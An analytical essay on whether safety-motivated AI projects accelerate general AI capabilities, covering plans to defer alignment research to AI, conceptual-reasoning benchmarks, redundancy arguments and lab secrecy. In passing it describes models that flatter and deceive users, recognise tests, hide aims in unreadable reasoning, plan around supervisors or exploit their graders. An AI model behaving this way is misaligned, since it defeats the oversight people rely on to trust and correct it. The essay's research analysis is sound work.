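A narrow output is a good sign, because a system that can only produce weather maps can't do AI research. But the method behind it may still be useful elsewhere. The first transformers produced only translations and grammatical diagrams, and other people later put the design to much wider use. A method that depends on its subject, such as a rule for weighting a weather model's errors by altitude, is more reassuring. One check is to remove the subject from the project's description. If that leaves "a network that trains faster on long sequences", people working on general AI will want it.

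Projects that make little use of large general models are also less likely to reveal how to improve them. Step-by-step prompting doesn't qualify because it relies on these models, even though it changes nothing inside them. A small budget doesn't show that a project is unlikely to speed up general AI, since researchers trained the first transformers on a single machine.

The last sign that a project is unlikely to speed up general AI is that it uses existing training techniques, as when a hospital trains a standard network on its own X-rays. A new reward scheme for teaching a language model radiology could speed up general AI, because another team could soon try the same scheme on software engineering.

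## Can the capabilities that alignment needs be advanced alone?

A hospital's X-ray classifier is unlikely to speed up general AI but won't help align it either. Some safety researchers want to first improve the skills that alignment work needs. They expect AI to do most safety research eventually, and want it to be good at that work before it is good at more dangerous things. Critics doubt that anyone can improve these skills without also speeding up AI research in general.

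### Handing safety research to a weaker AI

Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny set out one such plan in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). The plan concerns an AI's capability profile, meaning how good the AI is at each kind of task relative to other kinds. Two models can be equally capable overall while one writes better software and the other reasons better about questions whose answers nobody can check.

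In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith argues that solving alignment may take a lot of "conceptual research", which experiments and formal methods can't easily evaluate. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, an announcement from a group that collects training data for conceptual reasoning, gives philosophy as the typical example and also lists forecasts of the distant future and many questions in AI safety. For example, researchers may have to decide what counts as manipulation when a system understands people far better than they understand themselves. No experiment will settle this, and a panel of experts might still disagree after a month.

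Redwood Research expects companies to neglect these skills. Customers soon complain when a coding assistant fails, and a program can check its code, but an AI's poor judgement about long-term strategy doesn't reduce a company's revenue in the short term. Developers may therefore train mostly on tasks that are easy to check and rely on the skills carrying over to other work, which might happen only when the models are far more capable than safety research requires. However, many paying customers also have work that is hard to check, and Redwood Research thinks their demand could solve a reasonable part of the problem.

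The plan is to bring forward the date when AI can do all safety research by more than the date when it reaches more dangerous abilities. Suppose AI could take over safety research in 24 months and would reach a dangerous level in 30, six months later. A project that brings the first date forward by four months and the second by one widens the gap to nine months. If AI would otherwise have taken over safety research a month *after* reaching the dangerous level, the same project would let it do so two months before.

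Handing alignment work to a less capable system may also be safer. Redwood Research is particularly worried about general reasoning that people can't read, because it could help a misaligned model hide its aims. If better judgement lets a model with weaker hidden reasoning do this work, developers don't have to wait for a riskier one. The model doesn't need to be superhuman at everything, since it can use its strengths to make up for some weaknesses.

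Redwood Research calls the training methods fairly straightforward. Forecasting and games in which the player doesn't know how the game's world works both take judgement, but developers can score the results. Developers could also pay experts to judge work on the hard questions themselves, even if that is slow and expensive. They could test which kinds of training data improve conceptual work, then use much more of what helps. If a safety programme relied on mathematical proofs, it might be worth making the AI far better than humans at proofs and little else. Redwood Research is much less keen on making models more useful in general, because that would clearly speed up AI progress if it worked.

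The plan is less useful if any AI good enough for safety research is already far more capable than people in other ways. Human experts can learn a field from very little data. If safety research requires an AI that learns as efficiently, its developers could give it far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime, and it might quickly become superhuman. Redwood Research guesses that safety research doesn't require such efficient learning, but isn't confident.

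### Strategy, wisdom and agreements

In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, Wei Dai hopes that AI with better strategic judgement could help arrange a pause in AI development. The AI wouldn't need to solve alignment to do this, but Dai accepts that it would already have to be aligned, and warns that improving its strategic competence could make matters worse. An AI that can work out how to get two governments to agree could presumably also use that skill to prevent an agreement.

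In the note that proposes restricting AI research by AI, Forethought also lists abilities that governments should encourage, which it calls "artificial wisdom". They include forecasting, policy analysis, ethical reasoning, finding agreements that benefit both sides, and teaching decision-makers quickly. Forethought would like AI to be as far ahead of people at these tasks as it is at chess before more dangerous systems arrive. Governments could offer grants and prizes, or promise in advance to buy access to a system that passes a certain test. They might even want rivals to have some of these tools, because a country with an AI that is good at finding fair treaties may gain when the other side has one too.

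Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, accept that the market will supply most valuable applications soon after they become possible, so nobody will bring one forward by decades. Deliberate effort may bring forward an obviously profitable tool by a few weeks or months, and a tool that few investors want or have thought of by many months or even years. When AI is advancing quickly, even a short head start could be enough to put a defence in place before the danger it addresses arrives.

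Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt mostly suggest methods that don't require inventing anything, such as collecting specialised data, writing tests, building software around existing models, persuading companies to set computation aside, and fixing practical obstacles like a bad interface. A research group that wants AI to take over some of its work could start by saving the notes and conversations it normally throws away. They leave out learning algorithms and, in most cases, network designs, because these are usually too general to speed up just one application. They want perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk to concentrate on such tools now, which would be a large diversion of effort if the tools made little difference.

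The tools differ in how much they would speed up general AI. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes automated negotiation as peripheral to core AI progress. A good negotiation tool might attract investment to AI, but building it would also draw talented people away from other AI work, so the net effect is probably very small. Automating research in one field could speed up general AI more, because the methods may help to automate research in another. For such tools, Forethought would compare the benefit of having the tool earlier with what people would have achieved in the time lost to faster AI progress.

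Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that negotiation tools could help a small group gain and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could start a race to extort concessions through credible threats.

### Do alignment and AI research need the same skills?

In 2026 a critic of these plans argued that the same weaknesses hold back both kinds of research. Current AI systems weigh evidence poorly, struggle with vague problems and become unreliable when nobody can check the answer. Fixing these weaknesses would help people design new networks as well as align them. The critic isn't certain that the plans would do more harm than good, but thinks they take an unnecessary risk when other safety work looks equally promising.

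The failures that Kirgis and colleagues observed support the critic. A model that learned not to settle on an idea too early, or drop one after a weak experiment, would be better at both alignment and capabilities research, probably by similar amounts.

A researcher who builds datasets for conceptual reasoning replied to the critic that moral philosophy has little to do with AI research. Success in AI research depends on predicting what will happen, while deciding which values an AI should have, or how it should act when it knows that an exact copy of itself faces the same choice, depends on what is right or rational. Someone who gets much better at making such decisions doesn't thereby learn which optimizer will work.

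The supporter also thinks people confuse philosophical skill with creativity. If a program can check the answers, training can reward the one clever new idea in a billion attempts. Nobody could find such an idea among a billion philosophical arguments, so training on them would be more likely to reward noise, or arguments that fool the grader. A company that wants its AI researchers to be more creative would therefore do better to train them on mathematics and experiments than on philosophy.

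The reply is convincing for moral philosophy and parts of decision theory. It is weaker for strategy and for judging research, where success depends a lot on predicting what will happen. The skills that are easiest to advance alone may also be the ones that ordinary alignment research uses least, since much of that research, like capabilities research, consists of writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. The supporter agrees and would leave those parts to the companies, which already train for them as hard as they can. Other people could then work on the remaining questions, but they would speed up only part of alignment research, and not obviously the part that takes longest.

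The critic also suspects supporters of contradicting themselves. Supporters tend to say that outsiders can easily improve conceptual reasoning because companies neglect it, but that outsiders can't do much to speed up AI because companies have already made all the easy improvements. If the skills overlap, an easy improvement in one should be an easy improvement in the other.

The supporter replies that a model can have a general skill and still fail to use it in an unfamiliar subject. While working on decision theory questions, the supporter sometimes saw Claude Sonnet 3.5 or 3.7 argue for an action on the grounds that 0 is greater than 1. The supporter doesn't recall these models making such mistakes with numbers elsewhere, so a little training on decision theory might fix this without making them any better at mathematics. This shows that the supporters' two claims can both be true. But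 the example comes from old models, and such gains become rarer as models learn to apply their skills more widely.

### Techniques spread more easily than data

Even if a project improves only one skill, other people can learn from it how to improve the rest. The critic's example is step-by-step prompting, which came before reasoning models. If a safety group found a reliable way to train philosophical judgement, a company could try the same method to train judgement about which experiments to run. The company might gain more from the method than the safety group did, because it has far more computing power.

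There is less disagreement about new techniques than the argument suggests. The supporter accepts that they usually carry over to other subjects, and doesn't think inventing them is the best use of a safety researcher's time. The supporter suggests that philosophers could instead wear microphones and let developers train models on their discussions. Someone could also write a good set of test questions, or do the tedious work of getting an existing method, in which one AI grades another's answers, to work on philosophical essays. According to the supporter, capabilities researchers often say that a philosophy dataset is too far from anything their customers do to be much help.

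Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt draw nearly the same line by leaving out learning algorithms. They also note that training a model to do well on one test can improve its results on others, and they prefer tests where this happens less. So the critic's objection is a good reason to avoid general techniques, but a much weaker argument against specialised data.

Data can still be a problem if it is used to train a grader. A model trained on experts' ratings to grade arguments about alignment might also be good at grading proposals for capabilities research. People can test this, and the result may depend on whether the grader has learned to spot contradictions or has learned what moral philosophers find persuasive.

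The supporter is more worried about a different side effect, which the critic doesn't discuss. Companies already push so hard on AI research skills that an outside project is unlikely to add much. But few of them are trying to make models better at, say, finding flaws in the systems that supervise them. A project that improved this skill by accident could therefore make a big difference, and it couldn't be defended on the usual grounds that somebody else would have done it anyway. Strategic competence, in Dai's sense, seems more likely to pose this danger than moral philosophy, because a misaligned AI would also benefit from understanding how institutions react and where they are weak.

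### Time and trust

Some safety work needs calendar time. The critic mentions campaigning for a pause, raising money for a new alignment method and developing technology to verify how other countries use their chips. Better AI could help with parts of this, but having next summer's models now wouldn't make it much easier to get a bill through Congress, and it would leave less time to do so before general AI arrives.

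The size of this loss depends on how much the project speeds up AI research. Suppose that general AI is three years away and a project brings automated safety research forward by three months. If it also makes all AI progress 1% faster from now on, general AI arrives about 11 days sooner. That is a good trade for anyone who expects automated safety research to work, and a small loss for anyone whose only hope is legislation. With a 10% speed-up, as in the earlier example of a research agent, general AI arrives about 100 days sooner. That is more than the three months gained for safety research, so the project shortens the time between automated safety research and general AI, which it was meant to lengthen.

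The supporter points out that if AI can do safety research sooner, more safety work will also get done before general AI arrives, and the calculation has to include that work. The critic grants this for some kinds of research. They disagree more about advocacy. The critic expects companies to win any contest between AI lobbyists, because they have the most computation and may keep their best models to themselves. The supporter would train AI to assess whether a pause is a good idea, not to argue for one, so that the benefit goes to whichever side is right. This is a sensible aim for a dataset, but it helps only if the people in charge ask the AI and take its answer seriously.

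The critic also thinks trust will be a bigger obstacle than skill. An AI that takes over alignment research has to be good at it and honest about what it finds. Current models flatter their users and sometimes deceive them, and nobody has a reliable way to prevent this. The skills, though, may come with general progress. The critic would therefore rather work on alignment directly, for example by dealing with models' ability to recognise when somebody is testing them.

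According to the supporter, current models are aligned well enough for extra skill to be useful. Claude Opus 5.5 is much more helpful with alignment experiments than Opus 4.1 was, and most of the work behind that improvement was ordinary capabilities research. The supporter expects such research to make models more helpful with conceptual work too. Some fixes for misalignment also resemble capabilities research, such as making it harder for a model in training to exploit the AI that grades it.

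Both can be right, about different stages. As long as people check the results, a more skilled assistant gets more done even if nobody fully trusts it. Once the AI works on questions whose answers people can't check, skill without honesty is worse than useless, because a good arguer can make a bad plan look sound. In the earlier example, better training gave the AI the necessary skills after 20 months instead of 24. If developers can't trust it until month 26, the full handover doesn't happen sooner. The objection about trust therefore applies to a project whose main purpose is a full handover, but not to one that gives human researchers a better assistant.

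The plan also relies on companies to use the improvement cautiously. If a company hands over safety research once its AI has a certain level of judgement, better training means a weaker AI does the work. If it hands over on a fixed date, the AI will be as capable as it would have been anyway, and may be better at planning around its supervisors. A company that never hands over the work still takes on some of the danger but gets only part of the benefit.

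### Do these skills lag behind?

The plan makes sense only if conceptual skills lag behind AI's other skills. AI can already do some alignment research very well. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) reported that agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic had reduced ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

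All ten failures were measurable, so an agent could try an idea, look at the score and try again. METR found in early 2026 that agents had significantly worse judgement than human experts but were exceptionally strong when they could check progress easily and try many approaches. Chen and colleagues' work shows that much alignment research may need no special acceleration if someone has already worked out what to measure.

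AI is much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose between two safety proposals and compared the choices with experts' labels. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang reran the test in November on three newer models. Two scored near chance, and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

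With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even the best result is hard to distinguish from luck. A score slightly below chance doesn't mean much either. But the gap between 60% and 77% is large enough to take seriously, and there is no sign in the rerun that general progress is closing it.

Results from a larger set of tests are more hopeful. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three benchmarks into a single score, on which random guessing scores 0.

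| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Weight in the index | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rate arguments against a stated position as an expert would | 60% | 85 |
| ACCoRD | Give probabilities and preferences that don't contradict one another | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Answer questions about decisions that involve copies or predictions of oneself | 20% | About 100 |

The ceiling for LMCA is below 100 because experts don't fully agree, so a perfect model couldn't match every rating. ACCoRD doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. For instance, a model that gives a 30% chance that a claim is true can't consistently give a 40% chance that this claim and another are both true. The three ceilings put the best possible score on the index at 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. The highest score in August was 73.6, for Claude Opus 5.

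Conceptual reasoning seems to be partly separate from general ability. Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many other tests, but not on the conceptual reasoning index. A small difference between two models from the same company could be noise, though, and the researchers used Opus 5's answers to the questions that Fable 5 refused.

Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, which is some evidence against the view that companies neglect these skills. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect LMCA scores to approach their ceiling around August 2027. If so, a project that starts in December 2026 could bring that level forward by at most about eight months. Fable 5 already answers 98% of the decision theory questions correctly, so there is little room for improvement on them.

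A high score on LMCA would mean that a model judged short arguments about as Emery Cooper does, because Cooper rated nearly all of the 1,461 arguments. It wouldn't mean that the model was ready to run a safety programme. The experts who rated some of the same arguments agreed with each other much more than they agreed with models, so the ratings aren't merely one person's taste. But four of the index's six authors work at Redwood Research, so a test by people with less stake in the plan would be useful. Choosing a good research proposal probably also takes practical knowledge that judging a philosophical argument doesn't, which may be why models improve on one test but not the other.

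### How to settle the dispute

The critic has said they would be persuaded by examples of people improving a narrow skill in language models without finding a more general method that others could reuse. An experiment could look for such an example.

A team would make ten copies of a strong model. It would train five on expert-rated arguments about alignment and philosophy, and the other five on the same amount of unrelated material, using the same amount of computation. Each copy would then do two open-ended safety projects and two open-ended capabilities projects, such as inventing a training method. Experts would grade the results without knowing which copy produced them. The team would also test how well each copy found flaws in the systems meant to supervise it, the side effect that most worries the supporter.

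If the specially trained copies were much better than the others at safety research but no better at capabilities research, the objection about shared skills would not hold for that dataset. If they improved equally at both, the dataset would be ordinary capabilities work, even if it were called safety work. The team would need several copies of each kind because small differences in training can reverse a small side effect, as the experiments with mathematics problems showed. It should also repeat the test on a larger model, where skills may carry over more easily.

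Forty projects would cost at most $120,000 at the model budget that Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent. Training, chips for experiments and the graders' time would be extra. A second team could test how far the technique spreads by applying the training method, without the data, to decisions about capabilities experiments. If that worked on the first attempt, the safety group should expect companies to do the same.

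## Do redundancy and secrecy make a project less dangerous?

Companies can copy a published method, and often they would have found it anyway. Researchers who make this point judge a project by its counterfactual impact, the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, the project proposal from the time of GPT-2, says the best argument for not worrying much about capabilities is that if one researcher doesn't do the work, somebody else probably will, likely within six months. Its author had passed over ambitious capabilities projects out of caution, and always saw someone else do the same thing soon afterwards.

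### What is a six-month head start worth?

Suppose a team makes a discovery in January 2027 that others would have made in July. It can bring general AI forward by at most six months, and only if all other progress has to wait for it, which is rare. If the discovery is a training method that gives 10% more effective compute, rivals would have it from July either way, so finding it early doesn't directly improve a model trained in 2030. The early discovery has a lasting effect through what people did with the head start. If experiments that needed less compute made research 5% faster for those six months, the field would be about nine days ahead in July and would probably stay there. The same method would be worth 19 days of progress if nobody else ever found it, so redundancy only halves the effect in this example.

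The six months are also a guess, and the average delay can be much longer than the typical one. Suppose there is a 60% chance that others would need three months to make the discovery, a 30% chance that they would need a year, and a 10% chance that they would need five years. The average is 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 12 + 0.1 × 60 = 11.4 months, and more than half of it comes from the five-year case. An idea that looks obvious to its inventor may still take others five years to find.

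The AI safety company Conjecture gives a similar warning in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). It argues that before ChatGPT, few researchers worked at the cutting edge and they faced little commercial pressure, so good ideas could go unused. Its example is step-by-step prompting, which a small group of people around the text adventure game AI Dungeon knew about for a few years before it became widely known.

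A commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* disputes the example, saying that laboratories had often discussed the technique and that it became popular at about the time models became good enough to benefit, so almost no time was lost. The commenter also doubted that training models to reason this way had added much, since ChatGPT didn't depend on it. That doubt now looks mistaken, because reasoning models depend on this kind of training. The point about timing may still be right, since a technique that works only on large models can't help anyone without one.

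Commercial pressure is far greater now than in 2023, so the typical delay has probably shrunk for methods that companies are already looking for. It may not have shrunk for ideas outside the current approach, which are also the ones that could remove an obstacle nobody else is working on.

### Do early gains compound?

Conjecture adds that a small gain now can have a large effect later. In the comments, the post's defender imagines a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment. If the money grows by 20% a year, it becomes about $12 billion in ten years.

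But all other investment grows too. If total investment would otherwise have been $20 billion, the discovery makes it 10% larger now and 10% larger in ten years. At 20% growth, the total reaches any given level about six months early in both cases, so the lead in time stays the same even as the lead in dollars grows. A critic in the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* makes this point about exponential growth in general, and notes that the "small" gain in Conjecture's graph equals a third to a half of all the time left before catastrophe.

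Conjecture's claim would be right if progress increased its own growth rate, which is more plausible now that AI does some AI research. In a simple model of that kind, a 10% jump in capability cuts the remaining time by one eleventh, which is 11 months if general AI is ten years away and one month if it is one year away.

Individual discoveries may also hardly matter, if money and chips set a trend that progress follows regardless of who makes them. A commenter from AI Impacts describes preliminary, unpublished work that tested this on past advances in AI and other technologies. If progress followed a trend, it should slow after a large advance. In the data, large advances did not seem to affect the later rate of progress, which suggests that early discoveries do bring later ones forward. The dataset was small, and nobody had done rigorous statistics on it.

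### One researcher among thousands

Expert 8 in the 80,000 Hours survey argues that one more person adds very little to capabilities research, citing the roughly 6,000 NeurIPS authors. Companies already spend billions of dollars on capabilities, so a few people who worry about AI won't change the pace much. They may do more good by influencing the norms of the organisations where they work. Expert 8 also believes that losing time today matters fairly little for safety compared with being in a good position near the critical period.

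Expert 10 agrees that speeding up capabilities is bad, other things being equal, but thinks people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good, worry about it too much, because an engineer's effect is usually small and helping an organisation do better safety research can easily outweigh it. As conditions, Expert 10 says employees should spend at least 95% of their working time doing the job well, and use the rest to follow what the company is doing and object when something seems wrong. They should also avoid becoming so dependent on the job, financially or psychologically, that they couldn't leave.

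Conjecture objects that if every alignment researcher reasons this way, the small effects add up. If 300 people each add 1/6,000, together they add 5%. But the benefits of their work add up too, so the objection mainly shows that even a small harm needs a benefit to justify it.

If top researchers account for much of the progress, as Expert 9 believes, the average understates their contribution. For example, if 100 of the 6,000 produce half of the progress, each of them contributes 1.8 days of progress a year, while each of the others contributes about 45 minutes. Expert 9 adds that a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities both slows capabilities and speeds up safety.

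Redundancy protects least when the person hired regularly has ideas that nobody else has. If a company would have filled the job anyway, the harm is only the difference between the person it hires and the runner-up, which is probably small for an ordinary engineer but could be very large for someone that original. If the company is short of talent, it may hire both, and then the harm isn't limited to that difference.

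Companies behave as if a few people matter a great deal. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that some senior researchers who quit Google DeepMind must spend a year on paid leave before they can join a rival. Fortune (2026) reported that the departure of several leading researchers had raised doubts about whether the company could win the AI race. These reports show what employers and observers believe, but they don't measure how much individual researchers matter. The year of paid leave may also have more to do with what researchers already know than with what they would invent next.

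### An estimate for safety researchers

A commenter on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* complains that people rarely put numbers on the side effects of safety work, and suggests a simple formula:

*harm as a share of benefit = A × B × C*

*A* is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. *B* is how much they speed up capabilities, relative to how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. *C* is the harm of advancing capabilities by a month, relative to the benefit of advancing safety research by a month.

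If *A* and *B* are both 10%, then in a month safety researchers advance their own field by a month and capabilities by 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of a month, or about seven hours. If *C* is 10, the harm from those seven hours offsets the benefit of three days of safety research, which is 10% of the month's benefit.

The commenter puts *B* at 10%, *C* at 10, and *A* at 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines safety research. After further corrections, the commenter estimates the harm at about 1% of the benefit. One correction is that capabilities research accounts for less than 30% of what brings general AI closer, since chips and experience with products also contribute. The commenter suspects that many people in AI safety would put *B* at about 100%, and often at 1,000% for good alignment work, because such work finds ideas that ordinary capabilities researchers miss.

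| Safety researchers as a share of all (*A*) | Side effect on capabilities (*B*) | Relative harm of a month (*C*) | Harm as a share of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10 | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 10 | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 50 | 50% |
| 10% | 100% | 10 | 100% |
| 1% | 1,000% | 10 | 100% |
| 10% | 1,000% | 10 | 1,000% |

A smaller safety field looks better in this table because each member contributes a larger share of safety progress. The result depends most on *B*, whose estimates differ a hundredfold. *B* is an average over very different projects. If 99 projects have no side effect and the hundredth advances capabilities ten times as much as direct work would, *B* is 10%. A typical safety researcher then has no side effect to worry about, but the hundredth project may do ten times more harm than good.

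The formula also assumes that safety research works. If only a fifth of it does any good, every figure in the last column is five times as high. The commenter recognises this and thinks the real disagreement is usually about whether safety research works, since useless research wouldn't be worth doing even if it had no side effects.

If the commenter is roughly right, refusing to work on any topic with a side effect is a bad tradeoff. The commenter guesses that giving up 30% of possible topics does at least two to four times as much damage as shrinking every topic by 30%, because researchers crowd into the topics that remain. But the estimate doesn't justify an ordinary capabilities job, which produces no safety progress to offset the harm.

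### Why some experts care most about publication

Experts 3 and 5 in the 80,000 Hours survey insist on secrecy because they expect general AI to destroy humanity if it arrives before anyone can align it. Expert 5's rule is "Closed is cooperating. Open is defecting." Expert 5 objects to publishing papers, releasing models and code, drawing attention to the techniques behind a secret advance, showing off exciting results, and making AI companies look so profitable that other people start one.

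Expert 3 allows capabilities research only by a private team that understands the danger and can refrain from using an unsafe system. The team must also be able to tell when its system is unsafe, which Expert 3 considers much harder than trying to align it. If several teams believe they meet this standard, the outcome depends on the most overoptimistic one. If each of five teams has a 10% chance of wrongly releasing a disastrous system, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Expert 3 also expects teams that promise future secrecy to publish enough clues beforehand for others to follow, perhaps because they otherwise can't hire the best people.

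Whether secrecy delays general AI depends on who keeps the secret. If a university group finds a better training method and doesn't publish it, the leading company has to find it independently, so the first general AI may come later. If the leading company finds it, secrecy doesn't slow that company but does increase its lead. Suppose the company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and the method is worth four months of progress. If it publishes the method, both companies gain four months and its lead is still three. If it keeps the method secret, its lead grows to seven months, and it could use four of those for safety work without losing its original lead, though nothing forces it to.

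### Relations between laboratories

Expert 11 would accept a capabilities job that builds trust between laboratories. Expert 11 considers this trust most important because the first few laboratories to build transformative AI will need to agree on norms and enforce them. Otherwise, many smaller laboratories may form, and one of them may do something rash. Expert 11 advises people who can't judge such social effects to stay out of capabilities research.

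This view has an exception for rare insights. If an employee thought of something that would bring general AI six months closer, Expert 11 says telling the employer would probably do more harm than good. The employee could keep quiet and go on improving relations. That is a strange position for someone whose value depends on good faith, although few employees will ever face the choice. Keeping quiet also achieves very little if a colleague will have the same idea next month.

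Expert 11 doesn't object to basic capabilities work at a small laboratory that isn't advancing the state of the art, but does object to things like reproducing GPT-4 and releasing it without OpenAI's safeguards.

The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reports that the two rivals came close to an agreement to test each other's systems, the kind of cooperation Expert 11 would welcome. Competition law makes wider agreements risky. Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) describes a complaint in which four consumers allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to slow AI. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating the pace of AI development would require an antitrust waiver. Executives who fear such lawsuits may say less in public about cooperation, which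 would make it harder for others to judge their good faith.

### What laboratories publish and withhold

Large AI companies now publish much less of their research than Expert 5 feared, mostly for commercial reasons. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) cites a Financial Times report, based on accounts from seven current and former scientists, that Google DeepMind had made its vetting of papers stricter and more bureaucratic to protect its competitive edge.

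许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, reports a study by a team under John Ioannidis, who studies how science works at Stanford. The team looked for papers by all 317 private AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion at some point between 1998 and 2025. They counted only papers with a company researcher as first or corresponding author, and found 2,077. More than half of the companies had none. OpenAI's papers received nearly 40% of the citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more such papers.

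The study left out blog posts and technical reports, where many AI companies now announce their work. It therefore shows that they have largely abandoned scientific papers, but not how much useful detail they still release. One researcher quoted by 许 thinks it hardly matters where a company publishes, as long as it releases enough code, data or model parameters for others to check its claims. The study also suggests a problem with Expert 8's figure, since a count of conference authors misses people who do influential work at a company and never publish it.

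Another researcher explains why companies have little reason to publish. Google patented parts of the transformer, but nobody pays Google to use it.

Commercial secrecy gives Experts 3 and 5 only part of what they want. A company that hides its training method to make money will usually advertise the resulting model as widely as it can, which attracts the investment and new competitors that Expert 5 wants to avoid. Pachocki's decision to publish OpenAI's pre-training measurements for safety reasons is an exception.

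### What secrecy costs

Information that shows whether a model is dangerous is often information that a competitor would want. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, although both had just promised them independence. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take secrets to rivals. Proposals included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. One person told Reuters that the overlap between trade secrets and information about risk can lead to arguments and redactions. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how much readers can lose this way, with more than half of its most informative evidence removed.

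*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) adds the companies' replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, but it usually removes secret details and lets evaluators say when the cuts are large. Disclosing large cuts is valuable because readers at least learn that something important is missing.

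Without such checks, the public depends on leaks. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say that the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast. Outsiders can't test unreleased models to check this claim.

Secrecy can also keep a safety method from the companies that need it. In the example with five teams, suppose one team finds a way to halve its 10% risk. If it keeps the method secret, the chance that at least one team causes a disaster falls from 41% to 38%. If all five use it, the chance falls to 23%. A safety method that also improves capabilities is harder to judge, because sharing it may bring all five teams to the dangerous stage sooner.

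Secrecy can also keep a group from gaining credibility. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research* accepts that MIRI, the institute that later drafted the treaty, had a reasonable case for keeping its research secret. But few machine-learning researchers had heard of MIRI, and the piece suggests that a successful publication might make them take its warnings more seriously, even if it advanced capabilities somewhat.

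### How long does a secret last?

Secrecy delays other people only until they find the method themselves. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning from users and didn't publish the training method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1 on mathematics, and published its parameters and a paper explaining how DeepSeek trained it. The secret lasted a little over four months after o1's release, though OpenAI must have had the method for some time before that.

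The release itself probably shortened the delay, because OpenAI's chart of o1's scores showed rivals what to look for and that it would work. Once DeepSeek published its method, smaller groups could follow quickly. Xie and colleagues trained their model on knights-and-knaves puzzles about a month later. Secrecy had kept the method from small groups more effectively than from a well-funded competitor.

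Preference training spread much more slowly, even though OpenAI had published its early work on it. According to Christiano's critic, only Anthropic had followed OpenAI by the time ChatGPT was released. Companies can ignore a published method while they see little profit in it, but a method can stay secret for only months once a successful product shows its value. So Expert 5's objection to showing off results matters at least as much as the objection to publishing papers.

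Two cases from 2026 suggest that some secrets may last longer. OpenAI's pre-training loss began to fall much faster early in the year, but outsiders couldn't measure the change until Pachocki published the figures months later. Rivals can learn from those figures that faster progress is possible, but not how to achieve it. In Epoch AI's test, neither of the models that hadn't seen the recent training method came close to matching it. Rivals therefore can't yet rely on AI agents alone to rediscover a hidden method, though researchers working with such agents might do much better.

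The method behind o1 stayed secret for about four months after release. A year of paid leave for a departing researcher is about three times as long, and may be enough to protect a company's next product. For someone who wants decades to solve alignment, a delay of a few months or even a year is useful only if people spend it on safety work.
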